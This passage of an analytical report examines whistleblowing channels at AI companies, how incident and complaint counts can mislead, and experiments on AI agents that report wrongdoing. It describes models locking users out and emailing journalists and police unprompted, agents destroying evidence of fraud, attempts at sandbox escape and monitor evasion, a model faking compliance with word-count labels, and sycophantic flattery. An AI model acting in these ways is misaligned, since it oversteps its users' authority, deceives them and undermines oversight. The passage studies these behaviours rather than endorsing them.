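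The auditors don't accept every claim companies make. In the institute's 2025 questionnaire, Google appears to have claimed that it acknowledges reports within seven days, sends updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. The auditors gave it 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Their caution is reasonable, but it means Google's score depends partly on which unverified claims they chose to accept.

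Meta's score more than doubled after it answered the questionnaire, which it had not done in 2025. It got full marks for protecting staff who report breaches of its AI safety framework, although it told the institute it was still developing the procedure for such reports. Meanwhile, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute records such cases separately from the 29 features. It concluded that Meta's conduct undermined the company's reasonable policy scores.

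Google's results give a rough idea of how much the scores can move without a change in policy. In 2026 Google skipped the whistleblowing questions, stating that nothing had changed since the previous year. The auditors changed 11 of its 29 scores anyway, and its average rose by 0.7. Its score for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 to 0, and its score for protecting investigators rose from 0 to 8. If Google was right, these changes came from the grading, and the 0.7 rise is more than twice the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

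Google's score also seems to contain an arithmetical error. Google has 10 points for each of the four AI safety features but only 9 for the category they make up. With 10, its overall score would be about 5.8 and it would rank first.

The order of the top three companies therefore means very little. The gap between them and DeepSeek or Z.ai is too large to be grading noise, but the scores measure what companies disclose, so DeepSeek could have a good internal channel and still score 0.

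### Whether companies publish results

AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers on how much they disclose, not on the quality of their policies. All six reach Level 0, which requires little more than acknowledging that a policy exists. Level 1 requires publishing the policy, and AIWI lists only OpenAI as meeting it. It still marks Anthropic "No", which may be out of date or may mean that a partial policy doesn't count. None of the six reaches Level 2, which requires publishing results as well.

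AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases, which suggests that AI developers could publish them too. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three, whereas the Future of Life Institute ranks Google near the top. The two results are compatible if AI developers as a group are behind other large companies. The two organisations' work is not fully independent, because AIWI supported the institute's research on policy quality.

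### What staff know and trust

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of the leading developers and found that "a large share" did not know or understand their company's internal system. It doesn't state how many people it interviewed or how it found them. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one insider said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on whistleblowing. These accounts are good evidence that such fears exist, but not of how common the fears are.

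AIWI has designed a larger survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI can take part. A five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extension cover whether they have concerns, what stops them from speaking up and which reporting channels they know about. Respondents may skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank companies.

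It is hard to check that an anonymous respondent works at one of these companies. AIWI plans to recruit through verified entry points, include questions that only an insider would find easy, and remove contradictory answers. It will also monitor how people move through the survey. That is a sensible check, but it seems to conflict with AIWI's promise on the same page to collect no metadata, and engineers worried about being identified might notice.

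Even with perfect checks, survey respondents may not be typical. Someone who had a bad experience has more reason to spend 15 minutes on a survey about speaking up, while the most frightened people may avoid it. Companies can also make recruitment harder. According to Transformer, AIWI received the cease-and-desist letter after asking a company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

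Developers could survey their own staff much more easily, since they have a complete staff list. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The company would need to let an outsider run the survey, or staff might give the answer they think their employer wants.

Surveys of other industries suggest that the fear is not unique to AI. The accounting firm EY surveyed 5,464 people in 53 countries between October 2023 and January 2024. Of those who had used a whistleblowing hotline, 54% said they had faced pressure not to, according to Insurance Journal (2024). This percentage leaves out anyone the pressure stopped from using one.

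### How often people report internally first

According to a 2021 figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, about 75% of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first reported internally. In *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI expects staff at AI developers to behave the same way. This may well be right, but the figure is weak evidence for it because it covers only award recipients.

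The commission pays awards only for tips that lead to successful enforcement with large penalties. Award recipients are therefore people who found serious wrongdoing, had good evidence and were willing to go to the government. They don't include employees whose companies fixed the problem after a first internal report, or employees who never told anybody.

Suppose 100 employees each discover a fraud. Sixty report it internally, and their companies deal with 45 of the cases. The other 15 people go to the commission, as do five who never told their employer, and 35 say nothing. Of the 20 people who went to the commission, 75% had reported internally first. Now suppose that 80 employees say nothing, 15 report internally, get nowhere and then go to the commission, and five go straight to the commission. The figure is again 75%, although only 15 employees reported internally instead of 60. These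 numbers are invented and assume that every tip earns an award, but they show that a company can't use the commission's figure to estimate how many of its staff would use its channel.

A survey of employees in general avoids some of this selection. Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct* (2012) summarises one by the nonprofit Ethics Resource Center, which received more than 4,000 responses. Only one in six employees had ever reported misconduct to an outside body, and 84% of those had tried their company's procedures first. Just 2% had gone outside without ever telling their employer.

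The survey supports the general pattern better than the award figure does, but it dates from 2011 and was not about AI. Reporting a dangerous model also differs from reporting a false invoice, because the model may be legal. That could make AI staff more likely to report internally, or more likely to go to the press.

AIWI lists six AI insiders who eventually put their names to their public disclosures, in cases that unfolded over years. It also found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

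AIWI sees a new pattern in the larger number of anonymous cases. That may be right, but recent cases are also more likely to be anonymous than old ones because anonymous sources sometimes come forward later. Journalists have also become much more interested in AI. The list counts cases rather than people, so an article with two dozen sources might count as one case. It also leaves out concerns that a company resolved privately or that a regulator is still investigating.

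### Incident databases and company totals

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely heavily on news reports and other public accounts, so they usually omit unpublished events. On 1 August 2026, a count of agent break-ins could have included Hugging Face and Anthropic's three cases, but not the earlier cases of the Australian Medicare portal and the German wiki, which were still secret. Totals for recent months therefore tend to grow as older events become public, and a chart made too early can show incidents falling when they have not.

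The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and took three days, and it could reasonably count as one incident, 700, or something in between. If a database switched from counting attacks to counting agents, its total would rise sharply even if misconduct had not increased.

Companies' own totals are hard to interpret for other reasons. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 counts decisions to refer users, not the dangerous users it missed. The Future of Life Institute lists nine OpenAI reports on malicious use between February 2024 and February 2026. These include numbers of banned accounts and the operations OpenAI stopped, but a company can only ban accounts it detects. If bans double, its users may have become more dangerous or its detection may have improved.

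Bounty totals depend on what a programme pays for. Because OpenAI's public programmes exclude jailbreaks, a fall in payments wouldn't show that its models had become harder to jailbreak.

Companies may also report activity without giving a total. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, it said that they had done so, but not how much they had shared or which companies had shared what.

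### The claim of tens of thousands of incidents

In October 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrote that OpenAI and other AI firms were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The number comes from an Axios story of 26 September. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, attributes it to unnamed sources and defines the incidents as occasions on which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, a much broader category than "security incidents" suggests.

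These steps include getting around safeguards, creating message boards and trying to avoid monitors. Some happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. Common Dreams mentioned that some were attempts, but not that some tests were meant to provoke misbehavior or that most incidents had caused no known harm. A reader could easily conclude that AI models had broken into tens of thousands of computer systems.

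The number is also less surprising given how many tests the companies run, which Mills's sources put at hundreds of thousands or more. If a developer ran 600,000 tests and its models did something problematic in 5% of them, it would have 30,000 incidents. The one measured rate Mills gives comes from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, which says the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. But Anthropic designed that experiment so that the model could complete the task only by escaping, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

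The incidents still matter. A failed attempt to evade a monitor can reveal the same flaw as a successful one, and the total includes some real-world cases that the public hadn't heard about. But the total doesn't measure how well any reporting channel works, because it counts model actions under review, whether or not anyone reported them.

### Why a rise in reports is hard to interpret

The number of reports a company receives depends on how much people use its product, how often something goes wrong and how often anyone reports it:

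Reports = tasks × rate of harmful events × share of events reported

Suppose Halden's agents carry out a million tasks in January, and 20 in every 100,000 end in a harmful event, such as deleting a customer's files. That makes 200 events. If customers report one in ten, Halden receives 20 reports. In June it receives 40. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways the reports could double.

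| | Tasks | Harmful events per 100,000 tasks | Harmful events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 million | 20 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| June, if the agent became less safe | 1 million | 40 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| June, if use doubled | 2 million | 20 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| June, if reporting became easier | 1 million | 20 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| June, if the agent became safer while use doubled and reporting became easier | 2 million | 10 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

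If use doubled, twice as many customers suffered harm, though the agent was no worse at any given task. If reporting became easier, nobody was worse off and Halden learned about more of its failures. In the last row, the agent was twice as safe per task, but a newspaper with only the number of reports could write that problems with Halden's agents had doubled.

Halden knows how many tasks its agents carried out and could publish that number alongside the reports. It could also estimate the rate of harm by reviewing a random sample of tasks. If reviewers found 20 harmful events among 100,000 tasks in January, Halden could infer that about 200 had occurred among all million tasks. Since it had received 20 reports, customers would have been reporting roughly one event in ten. The estimate would be imprecise, and reviewers might miss some harmful events, but it would be far more informative than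 the number of reports alone.

Counts of staff reports have the same problem. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. Staff at those firms may have trusted the channel enough to report problems while the problems were still small. Firms that can afford a good compliance office may also avoid trouble in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that encouraging reports prevents fines. But it does give a good reason not to treat a high number of staff reports as a sign of a badly run company.

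A developer can review a random sample of an agent's logs, but it can't sample its employees' concerns that way. It can instead use an anonymous survey to ask employees whether they had a safety concern in the past year and whether they reported it. If 50 of 1,000 employees had a concern and only 10 reported it, the compliance office is hearing about one concern in five, however quickly it answers the ones it receives.

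## Experiments in which AI models report wrongdoing

A company's AI agents may have read evidence of wrongdoing that no employee has seen. An agent that checks invoices or sorts email goes through thousands of documents, and if it can send email, it can also tell someone what it found. Researchers have tested when models report wrongdoing, mostly in invented companies with staged evidence.

### Whom a model can report

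While an employee usually has one employer, *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as having at least two masters, the producer that built it and the user it serves. The agent could report either of them, another agent it works with, or its own conduct.

The agent has the producer's specification and can observe what the user does, but it can't observe the producer's staff at work, so it is better placed to detect a user committing fraud than a developer skipping a test. In the fictional Halden case, the test agent had the contractor's instruction to try outside addresses. It could have found the manager's false safety form only if someone had left the form in a folder it could open.

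A report about a user may breach the user's privacy. Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a smart speaker that records people planning a terrorist attack, and a smart house that calls the police after detecting marijuana smoke from a teenager's room. Many people would want the first report and be appalled by the second, although both devices would pass on evidence of a crime. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy in the home, and want governments to take a position because household devices can already monitor people.

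A report about a producer can concern something as mundane as website tracking. Many websites use a consent tool to record whether a visitor accepts tracking, and studies have found that some collect data without consent. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest adding a feature that alerts the producer when a site does this, then an auditor if nothing changes, and ultimately the user and regulators. An investigator can easily check such a report by comparing the visitor's choice with the data the site collected.

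An agent with an email account can report wrongdoing without an official channel, so developers need to decide where reports may go. If nobody has chosen a recipient, where a report goes depends on the model's training and the wording of its instructions.

### The Claude Opus 4 tests

In May 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 could report egregious wrongdoing by its users. This happened in pre-release tests where the model had access to a command line and its system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys it) contained something like "take initiative". According to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted by Willison, the model frequently took very bold action, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and the police.

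The passage uses the word "frequently" without giving a percentage. It also describes the three conditions together, so readers can't tell how much each one contributed. Of the three, the wording of the prompt is the most worrying for ordinary businesses. A manager might write "take initiative" so that an agent stops asking permission for routine tasks such as renaming files, without realizing that the instruction could also affect whether the agent contacts a newspaper.

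Anthropic listed the results under "high-agency behavior". VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities, press* quotes the company as calling this kind of whistleblowing "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warning that it could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. Earlier models had done the same thing less readily. Anthropic advised users to be cautious with such prompts. This advice is sensible, but it leaves a lot to customers, who know less than Anthropic about how its model interprets the prompts.

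Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* asked how a compliance department should handle an agent that decides on its own to contact a regulator, and noted that Claude had never actually alerted one.

### Later tests and what they leave out

Agrawal and colleagues studied the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They built WhistleBench, a set of scenarios for measuring how likely different models are to disclose wrongdoing without the user's instruction or consent. According to Slavkovik and colleagues, an attempt counts if the agent emails a government official, a media liaison or an internal authority, or if it saves incriminating correspondence to an unsanctioned place without the user's approval or knowledge.

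This definition covers acts with very different consequences. A compliance officer can quietly check an allegation and drop it, but nobody can recall an email to a journalist. Suppose two models each make 20 attempts in 100 runs, one always writing to compliance and the other always to the press. Their overall rates are the same, but most companies would much rather use the first.

Separate figures for each recipient would also show whether an approved internal contact changes what a model does. Researchers could run every scenario twice, adding a compliance address the second time. If emails to outsiders fell from 20 to 5 and compliance received 15, the address would have redirected most of the reports. If outsiders still received 20 and compliance received another 20, the address would have produced more reports without keeping any of them inside the company. (These numbers are invented.)

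Researchers also disagree about what a good result would be. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether agents would secretly report evidence of illegal activity to Chinese authorities in one scenario and American authorities in another. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of agents whose company's interests conflict with the law, objects that the earlier work never specified how the agents should behave. This matters because an agent that stays silent would pass a test of whether it deceives the user but fail a test of whether it helps to stop a crime.

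In the 2026 study's scenarios, AI agents explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime, the opposite danger to reporting too eagerly. An agent can therefore be the only witness to a crime and also destroy the evidence. The Opus 4 scenarios encouraged initiative, while these gave agents goals that favoured the company, so the difference in behaviour may be due as much to the instructions as to the models.

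A simulated office in which the company is guilty can't measure false accusations, because every report is correct. It can show only how often the model stays silent. To measure false accusations, researchers also need a version of the same office in which the company is innocent. For example, payments to an unknown consultant could be bribes in one version and legitimate in the other, where a contract in a different folder explains them. A model that writes to the police in both versions is reacting to suspicious-looking payments without investigating them.

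Real files are also messier than staged ones, with missing attachments, private jokes and arguments settled by telephone. A model may recognise that an invented company is a test and behave differently. OpenAI instructs its models to act as if their actions have real effects even when they are probably in a simulation, but they may not comply. Even an accurate reporting rate from a simulation wouldn't predict how many reports a deployed model will send, because that also depends on how often agents come across evidence and what tools they have.

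### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried a narrower kind of report, in which a model admits its own breaches when asked. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it to confess. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

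During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make it look as though it had complied, then admitted in its confession that it had not kept to the counts.

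OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all answers, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its breaches. The proportion it missed depends on how often it broke an instruction:

Share of breaches missed = 4.4% ÷ share of answers containing a breach

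| If this share of answers contained a breach | The model failed to confess to this share of breaches |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 8.8% |

The first column is hypothetical, but the range shows why a developer should publish both numbers. The developer should also publish the rate of false confessions, in which a model reports a breach that didn't happen, because someone has to check those reports too.

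In another experiment, a weak, easily fooled model scored both the answers and the confessions of the model being trained. The answers got worse as the trained model learned to exploit the weak scoring, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. This is encouraging because developers rarely have a perfect judge. OpenAI's explanation is that giving a truthful account with evidence is generally easier for a model than inventing a consistent false one. That may become less true as models get better at inventing false accounts.

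Most of the missed breaches occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. Confessions are therefore better at exposing shortcuts the model has detected than breaches of rules it has misinterpreted. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data, and stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

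At Halden, a good confession would have listed both the rule against leaving the practice network and the contractor's line that contradicted it. The investigators would then have had the line on the first morning instead of having to find it in the project files. But the confession wouldn't have mentioned the manager's form. It would also have gone only to Halden, so someone there would still have had to read it and warn the freight company that lost its records.

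### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids them from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality" and gives whistleblowing as an example. The October 2025 edition gives this ban the highest level of authority, so neither a business customer nor a user can override it. OpenAI concedes that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

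The ban applies to goals the model adopts for itself. A company could probably still instruct its agent to email the compliance office about any payment without an invoice, because the report would then be part of the assigned task. The agent must stay within an agreed scope, which covers its permitted goals, acceptable side effects and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI counts sending an email as a side effect, so a careful company would specify the address and the kinds of evidence that justify emailing it.

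Without such an instruction, the model can politely object to the person it is working for. This works well if she has made an honest mistake, but if she is stealing from the company, objecting gives her a chance to hide the invoices.

OpenAI refers cases involving imminent violence or other severe risks to public safety to the police. These referrals normally wouldn't cover an accountant falsifying her employer's books or most misconduct by OpenAI itself.

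OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and the model's limits. A larger revision on 29 October reorganised the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and added guidance on oversight, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The emphasis on human intent and oversight is consistent with a ban on independent whistleblowing, but the 2025 wording may have been changed or removed, so a company writing instructions for an agent should check the new edition.

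Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the "final authority", with which all other training and instructions should be consistent. A customer's instruction to "take initiative" therefore shouldn't permit Claude to do anything the constitution rules out. Anthropic also says that publishing the constitution lets people tell intended behaviour from unintended behaviour. This distinction matters to whoever receives a complaint that Claude reported a customer. If Anthropic intended the report, the complaint is about company policy, whereas an unintended report is evidence of a flaw for engineers to fix.

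### Whether a model should have somewhere to go

The most obvious reason for restraint is the risk of false accusations, such as the false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A human informant can also lie or misremember, but usually harms only a few people. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and if it mistakes a legitimate accounting practice for fraud, it could accuse every one of them that uses the practice.

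Someone could also plant evidence. A competitor who gets a forged email into a shared folder might induce a company's own agent to report the company to a regulator, and the accusation would look especially credible because it came from inside. The agent may have no way to call the supposed sender or ask a colleague whether the email seems odd.

The law is unsettled too. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches, but Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it protects an engineer who builds a system to report breaches automatically, and who would be liable for a wrongful report. A developer can't settle either question in its instructions to a model.

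On the other hand, a model may be the only one to detect misconduct. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that AI systems process more data than people can monitor. Companies often use agents so that nobody has to read every invoice, which means that no honest person may see a fraudulent one. If the agent can report only to its user, and the user committed the fraud, the company will probably never find out.

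Slavkovik and colleagues propose a formal procedure for reports about producers. A report counts as protected whistleblowing only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It breaches a duty of secrecy and uses an authorised reporting channel.
2. The agent had privileged access to the information.
3. The agent alleges non-trivial wrongdoing by the producer.
4. The allegation is coherent, and reliable evidence doesn't contradict it.
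5. The agent uses the correct level of a ladder, where 0 is internal compliance, 1 an independent auditor and 2 a regulator.

They define the last condition as follows:

Correct level = (level 0) or (urgent and level 1 or 2)

An agent must report to compliance first unless the matter is urgent. The reporting sequence does not include the press. For a protected report, the institution running the procedure replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, limits access to the disclosed information and opens an investigation.

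In their explanation, Slavkovik and colleagues also allow escalation when compliance fails, but their formula includes only urgency. An agent that reported a slow-moving fraud, got no response and went to the auditor would fail the fifth condition unless the institution escalated the case itself. The rule needs a definition of failure, such as no reply within ten working days. The first condition could also exclude the least risky kind of report from the definition, because telling a producer's own compliance office may not breach any duty of secrecy.

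A pseudonym is of limited use to a model, which has no salary to lose. The greater danger is that the producer, which can inspect and modify the model, will retrain it or delete the model's logs. Investigators would need those logs and the exact version of the model, so a procedure for AI agents should require the producer to keep both.

AI developers also object to reporting channels because these cost money, expose things the developers might prefer to keep quiet, and could give an attacker a way to extract confidential information. The last objection is the most serious, but it applies mainly to channels that lead outside the company.

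For now, developers should forbid models from contacting outside authorities on their own initiative, but let every agent that handles sensitive work report to an internal address its users don't control. A person would check for innocent explanations and planted files before deciding whether to pass the report on. Allegations about the developer should go to a board committee or an independent auditor, since the compliance office may answer to the executives involved. Some companies will suppress the reports they receive, but an investigator can later request them and ask why nobody acted on them.

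## What studies of online communities show about split reports

Many people who notice a model misbehaving never use the company's form and instead ask on a forum whether anyone else has seen the same thing, as the office worker did when Halden's agent kept opening her forbidden folders. Companies mostly keep their handling of reports secret, but anyone can read a public forum, so researchers can count how often people report the same fault and see whether anyone from the company answers. People there usually discuss ordinary faults, such as worse answers or tighter usage limits, but these reports get split, merged and lost like more serious ones.

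### Where users report faults in public

An issue tracker is a public list of problems with a piece of software, where each problem has a page for comments. The AI coding agents Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and OpenCode (open-source) have trackers on GitHub, which hosts software projects. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, uses a forum instead. GitHub's own assistant, Copilot, has no separate tracker, so for *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools*, Haque (2026) had to search for reports about it among those for VS Code, the editor Copilot works in.

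Users also talk on Reddit, in forums called subreddits that volunteers moderate. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits about AI systems, covering October 2022 to December 2025. Other complaints go to X, Hacker News (a discussion site popular with programmers) or chat servers, which outsiders can't easily search.

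It isn't always obvious which company should receive a complaint. Users of Antigravity, Google's code editor, can run Anthropic's Claude models in it. When their usage allowances seemed to shrink, they started at least four threads on Google's developer forum. In *Severe quota drain issue after rate limit reset (Ultra Subscriber)*, a user's credits ran out after four or five prompts. Another user wrote in *AI Ultra Plan Quota Limits Killed After Latest Update* that three prompts to Claude had used 20% of his quota. A third, in *Sudden and Severe Changes to Model Usage Limits*, dated the change to the end of his first month. The fourth thread was titled *Extremely Frustrated with Claude Usage Limit Reset*. All four threads name Claude, but only Google could tell whether they described one fault, several faults, or a deliberate change in price.

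Posts also tend to leave out the details an engineer would need. Rahimzadeh and colleagues extracted about 505,000 mentions of AI systems from the posts they studied. Only 7.6% identified the exact model (provider, family, generation and size), and 41.5% named only the provider. Someone who writes "Claude got worse this week" may be using any of several models through any of several products. From a thousand such posts, Anthropic could learn that people were unhappy but would have little idea where to look.

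App reviews are easier to match to a cause. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked negative reviews of a chatbot app to the version each reviewer was using, and found that ratings fluctuated from one release to the next. Reviewers often compared the new version unfavorably with an older one. Just adding a version number to a report lets a developer sort complaints by the change that might have caused them.

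### Merging and closing duplicates

When several people report the same fault, a moderator can mark the later reports as duplicates and send everyone to a single thread. GitHub's *Marking issues or pull requests as a duplicate* explains that this lets a project track similar reports together and spares its maintainers unnecessary work. Since June 2026, GitHub has also shown people up to three possible matches while they write a report, according to GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026). They can read the matches or continue writing.

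A single thread can work very well. On 31 January 2026, a version of Claude Code was using up users' memory. Anthropic posted a notice on its status page, *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026), directing everyone to one GitHub issue, and declared the problem solved 48 minutes later. Everybody had the same symptom and the same version, so there was nothing to gain from separate discussions.

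Merging is riskier when a bot does it and nobody has fixed the fault. Claude researched and wrote *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, an analysis of Anthropic's tracker published by the GitHub user azkore (2026), so its figures need checking. It describes the rules in the tracker's public files as of March 2026. A bot compares each new report with older ones and lists possible duplicates. Three days later, a second bot closes the report unless its author objects with a thumbs-down. A third bot locks the page to comments a week after that. A user who still has the problem must then file a new report, which the first bot may match to the locked one.

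The analysis follows one fault through this process. People who renamed a saved session found that the new name later disappeared, and they filed at least 12 reports about this and related problems. Some worked out the cause from the program's code and proposed fixes. None of the 12 reports had a visible reply from Anthropic's staff. On a separate, related report, an engineer thanked the author and promised to raise the matter with the team, but no further response was public by mid-March. Staff may have been working on the fault without mentioning it, but users had no way to know.

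Two better sources support parts of this account. According to a note on a change to Anthropic's scripts, the scripts had been closing reports even after people replied to the warning, and the change fixed this error. Haque measured how four trackers handled 513 reports about visual accessibility, such as those from blind programmers whose screen readers could not find an AI tool's latest answer. Three language models had to agree that a report belonged in the set, and a person who checked 50 of the selected reports confirmed that 47 belonged. The last column is the product of two of Haque's percentages.

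| Tool | Reports | Closed | A maintainer commented | Closed reports marked "completed" | "Completed" as a share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in VS Code | 122 | About 87% | 66.4% | 66.0% | About 57% |
| OpenCode | 57 | 84.2% | 19.3% | 58.3% | About 49% |
| Codex | 71 | 33.8% | 2.8% | 66.7% | About 23% |
| Claude Code | 263 | About 87% | 4.2% | 11.3% | About 10% |

The share of closed reports doesn't by itself show how responsive maintainers are. Claude Code and Copilot had similar shares, but bots closed 73.8% of all Claude Code reports, while people closed most of Copilot's. Codex had the lowest share of closed reports, yet a larger share of its reports were closed as "completed" than of Claude Code's. As Haque points out, that label doesn't prove that anyone fixed the barrier, and a maintainer can fix something without commenting. The study also covers only one subject,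 so bots may treat crashes or safety complaints differently.

Anthropic can reasonably say that it has no choice but to close reports in bulk. According to azkore's analysis, the tracker was receiving about 2,000 new reports a week. Other busy projects do the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, a 2026 study of coding agents, notes that people and bots closed 5,951 reports on the VS Code tracker in December 2025.

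The makers of Next.js, a tool for building websites, added a safeguard when they closed about 1,460 old reports. Anyone who had written or commented on a report could have it reopened by replying with a reason within 14 days. Next.js (2026) records that three reports had been reopened by 4 September and suggests that most of the closures were therefore right. That may be true, but people who had given up on a report might not have seen the notice. The safeguard is still good, because it takes almost no effort and lets people who still have a problem overrule the decision to close their report.

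Closing a duplicate can also throw away evidence. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in three coding agents, removed duplicates from its sample. That makes sense for learning what kinds of bug exist, but the same sample could not be used to estimate how many people each bug affected. Duplicates are also seldom identical. If Halden's agent ignores folder limits for 12 people, and all 12 are using the Windows version, the shared version is a strong clue to the cause. A bot that closes 11 of the reports without copying their details into the one left open makes that clue much harder to find.

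### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

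Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. At the time, OpenAI did not treat a problem with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, so the testers could report their doubts, but the reports had little influence on the decision.

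User feedback may also have helped to cause the fault. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training the update, and it thinks this probably pushed the model towards agreeing with people. A user whose plan ChatGPT has just called brilliant is unlikely to tap thumbs-down, though her sister might be alarmed by the same answer. Only the user can rate the answer privately, but anyone can react to a screenshot of it on a forum, so public discussion is a better way to catch a fault that users like even though it harms them.

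VentureBeat (2025) described growing concern among experts, former executives and users, and Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, mentioned hearing from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI doesn't separate the influence of these complaints from that of its own monitoring, so saying that the forums got the update withdrawn would give them too much credit. The forums also had an easy case, because everyone on the new version had the same model, it had changed on a known date, and the symptom was obvious and often funny.

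### Claude's worse answers in 2025

Anthropic had a harder case that summer, involving three bugs. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first bug much more common, and at the worst hour it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

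Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that users began complaining in early August, but the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. The company began investigating in late August. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and some people got terrible answers while others with the same subscription got normal ones.

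A real fault can go unnoticed among ordinary complaints. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations with a chatbot each day and complain about 1% of them, so the company receives about 1,000 complaints, give or take 100. One day a faulty server handles 800 of the conversations, and users complain about 10% of those. The server produces 80 complaints instead of the usual 8, but the total rises only from 1,000 to 1,072, which is within the normal range. If the company could sort the complaints by server, it would see that one server had ten times its usual number.

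Users can't sort complaints this way because they don't know which server answered them. Anthropic has that information, but its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. When someone posted about a bad answer on Reddit, other users might therefore sympathise but couldn't investigate, and Anthropic's engineers had no conversation to examine. Anthropic promised better tools for following up complaints from online communities without weakening privacy.

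Users' complaints were useful once the investigation was under way. After Anthropic confirmed the third bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, staff noticed users describing similar problems with Claude Opus 3 and reversed the faulty change there too on 12 September. Anthropic had posted its first detailed notice on 8 September. One programmer complained in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that the notice merely confirmed what users already knew. Users had noticed first, but noticing that answers had got worse was not enough to identify which of three bugs was responsible.

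Tracking overall opinion would not have revealed these bugs either. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that posts about Anthropic's models became more favourable between late 2023 and late 2025, with the negative share falling from 49% to 27%. A manager watching only that trend would have concluded that customers were becoming happier, and many probably were.

### Claude Code in 2026
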